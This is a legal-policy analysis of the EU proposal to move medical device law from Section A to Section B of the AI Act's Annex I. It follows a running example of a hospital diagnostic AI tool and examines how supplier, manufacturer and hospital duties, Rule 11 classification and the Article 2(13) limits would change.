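The proposal, COM(2025) 1023, is mainly a reform of device law. The European Commission (2025) began evaluating the MDR and IVDR in 2024 and found weaknesses that reduce the availability of devices, hurt European manufacturers and hold back innovation. Most of those manufacturers are small. According to the Council of the European Union's copy of the proposal, Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies with over 930,000 employees, an average of about 24 each.

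The proposal dates from 16 December 2025. Its main changes, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, include looser classification rules for certain devices, special pathways for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines at notified bodies. The proposal would also end the fixed five-year recertification cycle. The approval of individual changes would then matter more for a tool built on a language model, because the notified body would no longer review the whole file at fixed intervals.

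The proposal's very long title, as recorded by the Austrian Parliament, ends with an amendment to the AI Act "as regards the list of Union harmonisation legislation" in Annex I. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a testing company, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that device law would take precedence and that the AI requirements would in effect move into Annex I of the MDR and IVDR. Unlike Annex I of the AI Act, which lists legislation, these annexes contain the general safety and performance requirements that every device must meet.

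### The effect on the example

The table compares the present law with a move to Section B for C's tool as sold, without an urgency label.

| | Section A, from August 2028 | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Company C's requirements for the tool | Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act | Whatever device law requires |
| The notified body's check | Device law and the AI Act in one procedure | Device law, with any AI requirements it contains |
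| Hospital D's duties as deployer | Article 26 | None, unless new rules restore them |
| Written agreement between C and Companies A and B | Article 25(4) | No duty, unless new rules restore it |
| Company A's documentation of its model | Article 53 | Article 53 |

Little would change for C if the new device rules were as detailed as the old AI rules. C would still have to show how often the tool lists a torn aorta, and for which patients it does worse. But less detailed rules, such as a single line requiring "appropriate" training data, might let C pass without finding out which hospitals supplied Company B's notes.

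D's position would change more. The MDR regulates products and the companies that make or sell them, and it imposes few duties on the hospitals that use them. Member states only have to encourage and enable health professionals to report serious incidents. If the tool did worse for patients over 80, no EU rule on AI would require D to look for the gap or to suspend the tool after finding it. National law could impose some of these duties, and Germany already has an ordinance on operating medical devices. Writing the deployer duties into the MDR would be awkward because it leaves the organisation of health care to the member states.

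The proposal would affect the suppliers unequally. Company A would keep its duties under Article 53, but Company B has none, so C would have a right to information about the adapter only under its contract. The MDR requires C to control its suppliers, and a notified body can audit them where appropriate, but neither rule obliges B to sell to C on terms that C can accept.

#### Triage tools and in-house tools

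After a move to Section B, it is unclear whether the full duties would still apply to a version of the tool that also labels patients red, amber or green. Article 2(2) limits how much of the Act applies to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), the device route, but the label also makes the tool high-risk under Annex III. The Commission's draft guidelines treat both routes as applicable, which suggests that the full duties would still apply to triage. Under the joint FAQ, the device route alone prevails, so those duties would no longer apply. At present the label adds a few duties for D and perhaps an earlier start date, but after the move it could determine whether most of the Act applies.

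Hospitals that build their own diagnostic tools could have more AI duties than they do now. Such a tool isn't high-risk under the AI Act as long as it meets the conditions for in-house devices, but it must still meet the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR. If legislators put the AI requirements in that annex without limiting them to devices that need a notified body, the requirements would also cover in-house tools and class I software. That would close a gap that is hard to defend, although adding duties seems unlikely to be the aim of a simplification package.

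### Rule 11 and the number of independent checks

The reform could also take some AI tools out of the high-risk class. Under the current Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa and needs assessment by a notified body. If a looser rule put some of this software in class I, the manufacturer could assess it without a notified body. The software would then no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), whichever section of Annex I listed the device regulations.

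The tool that helps to diagnose mild eczema is independently checked in class IIa under device law and, from August 2028, under the AI Act. In class I it would get neither check, and C's competitors in dermatology could reach the market much more cheaply. C would probably gain nothing from this part of the reform, since any sensible classification would keep its own tool out of class I.

There seems to be no published count of the AI tools that would no longer need a notified body. The most likely candidates are those now in class IIa. The number depends on the final wording that Parliament and the Council agree on, and a small change could alter it considerably if most low-stakes diagnostic software is close to the threshold for needing a notified body.

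### The alternative already in force

Article 2(13), added by the 2026 amendment, addresses the same complaint about duplicate rules more cautiously. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because a Section A law already protects people equally well. According to Recital 5 of the amendment, each decision must identify the products concerned, the requirements or obligations being limited, and the conditions and scope of the limit. The limits must not reduce the level of protection.

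The limit applies only "to the extent that" the sectoral law is equivalent, so the Commission can lift part of a duty. For example, the MDR and Article 9 of the AI Act both require a risk management process, but the MDR's covers health and safety, while Article 9's also covers fundamental rights. The Commission could let C use its existing device process for the risk of a missed tear but still require it to consider whether the tool discriminates against patients who speak through an interpreter.

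The main difference from Section B is that under Article 2(13), an AI Act duty applies until the Commission has shown that device law makes it unnecessary, while under Section B, the duty does not apply until someone writes it into device law. Article 2(13) also does not change D's duties.

Article 2(13) leaves manufacturers uncertain about which AI Act duties they will still have to meet. The Commission will set the limits through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block but not rewrite. C may therefore have only a year between learning which duties remain and having to meet them. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to assume that both the AI Act and device law apply until the Commission adopts limits, and to build the AI requirements into the quality system they already run for device law.

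The two projects also conflict. Article 2(13) applies only to laws in Section A, so if the device regulations move to Section B, the Commission will have spent months deciding how to reduce duties that its other proposal removes.

### The arguments for and against the move

The device industry wants one set of rules for medical AI. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives two examples from the association's members. A company that makes AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer must already show under the MDR that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after release and manage its safety throughout its life. The maker of a glucose monitor with AI must do the same, and the association argues that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device. It says a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat this work without adding "a single meaningful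 patient safety check".

The argument about duplication has some force. C has to work with two sets of definitions, two tests for when a change needs approval, and guidance from several bodies that don't always agree. Companies have about 24 employees on average, so many will find the extra work a burden. But the AI Act largely avoids a separate pathway, because one notified body already checks compliance with both laws in one procedure. The claim about safety checks also goes too far. The MDR would require the pathology company to prove that its software finds cancer in the intended patients. But it has no rule as specific as Article 10 of the AI Act on where the training slides came from or who labelled them, and a clinical study that used slides from the same few laboratories may not reveal a flaw in either.

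Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues the opposite on behalf of patients. The non-profit, which works on access to medicines, warned Parliament in March 2026 that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations that come with it. It also rejected "mirroring" the AI requirements in device law as a solution.

That is accurate about the day of the move, because the high-risk label has no effect by itself in Section B. Whether it stays accurate depends on the mirror. Device law could contain requirements just as strict as Articles 9 to 15, and notified bodies would be accustomed to enforcing them there. The more serious worry is that a mirror would leave out the duties of hospitals and suppliers. Another is that C's tool would have no AI-specific requirements for a while if the move took effect before the new device rules were ready. Legislators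 could prevent this by delaying the move until those rules apply. Taylor Wessing likewise says the reform's success depends on the necessary delegated acts and standards being in place before 2 August 2028.

Germany's association of technical inspection companies, the TÜV-Verband, also opposes the move. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), issued as EU health ministers met in September, warned of a "sector exit" for medical devices alongside the device reform, and asked how politicians could call for tests of AI while deleting the rules on it. Some of the association's members work as notified bodies, so they lose income when a reform reduces independent checks. Their point about testing still holds, because the people who build a tool are poorly placed to notice which cases they forgot to test.

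Notified bodies have another reason to want a quick decision. Much of their work on applications may turn out to be unnecessary if medical devices leave Section A soon after the January 2028 deadline for designation under the AI Act.

### The votes so far

Parliament has already voted for the move once, on 26 March 2026, when it adopted its amendments to the bill that became the 2026 amendment. Amendment 44 would have abolished Section A and moved all its laws to Section B, including those on toys and lifts. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* calls this a major restructuring.

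According to MedTech Europe, the Council wanted medical devices to remain subject to both the AI Act and device law, and its view prevailed in the agreement of 7 May. The agreement moved machinery to its own sectoral law, but device makers got only the delay and possible limits under Article 2(13). The association immediately turned to the revision of the MDR and IVDR, calling it the "critical vehicle" for the concerns that the agreement hadn't resolved.

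In the latest vote, on 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on that revision, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but added some changes. The same day, the TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks.

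Together, these reactions suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. They don't show what conditions were attached, and those matter more for C and D than the move itself. The example would stay much as it is now if the text restored the duties of hospitals and suppliers in device law, but would change substantially if the text only required the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 into account.

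Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the committee's position can become law. Seven months ago, the Council insisted on keeping devices in Section A. It may give way this time, since the subject is now device law and health ministers are handling it, but the May agreement doesn't oblige it to. Until a new regulation takes effect, C's deadline remains 2 August 2028.

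C can prepare before the outcome is known, because its tests on torn aortas, its records of B's data and its logs would be useful under either law. If C's agreement with B promises only "the information required by Article 25(4)", B may no longer have to provide anything if that article stops applying to devices. C should therefore list the information it needs in the contract itself. Similarly, D can make a contractual right to accuracy figures for its own patient groups a condition of buying the tool from C.
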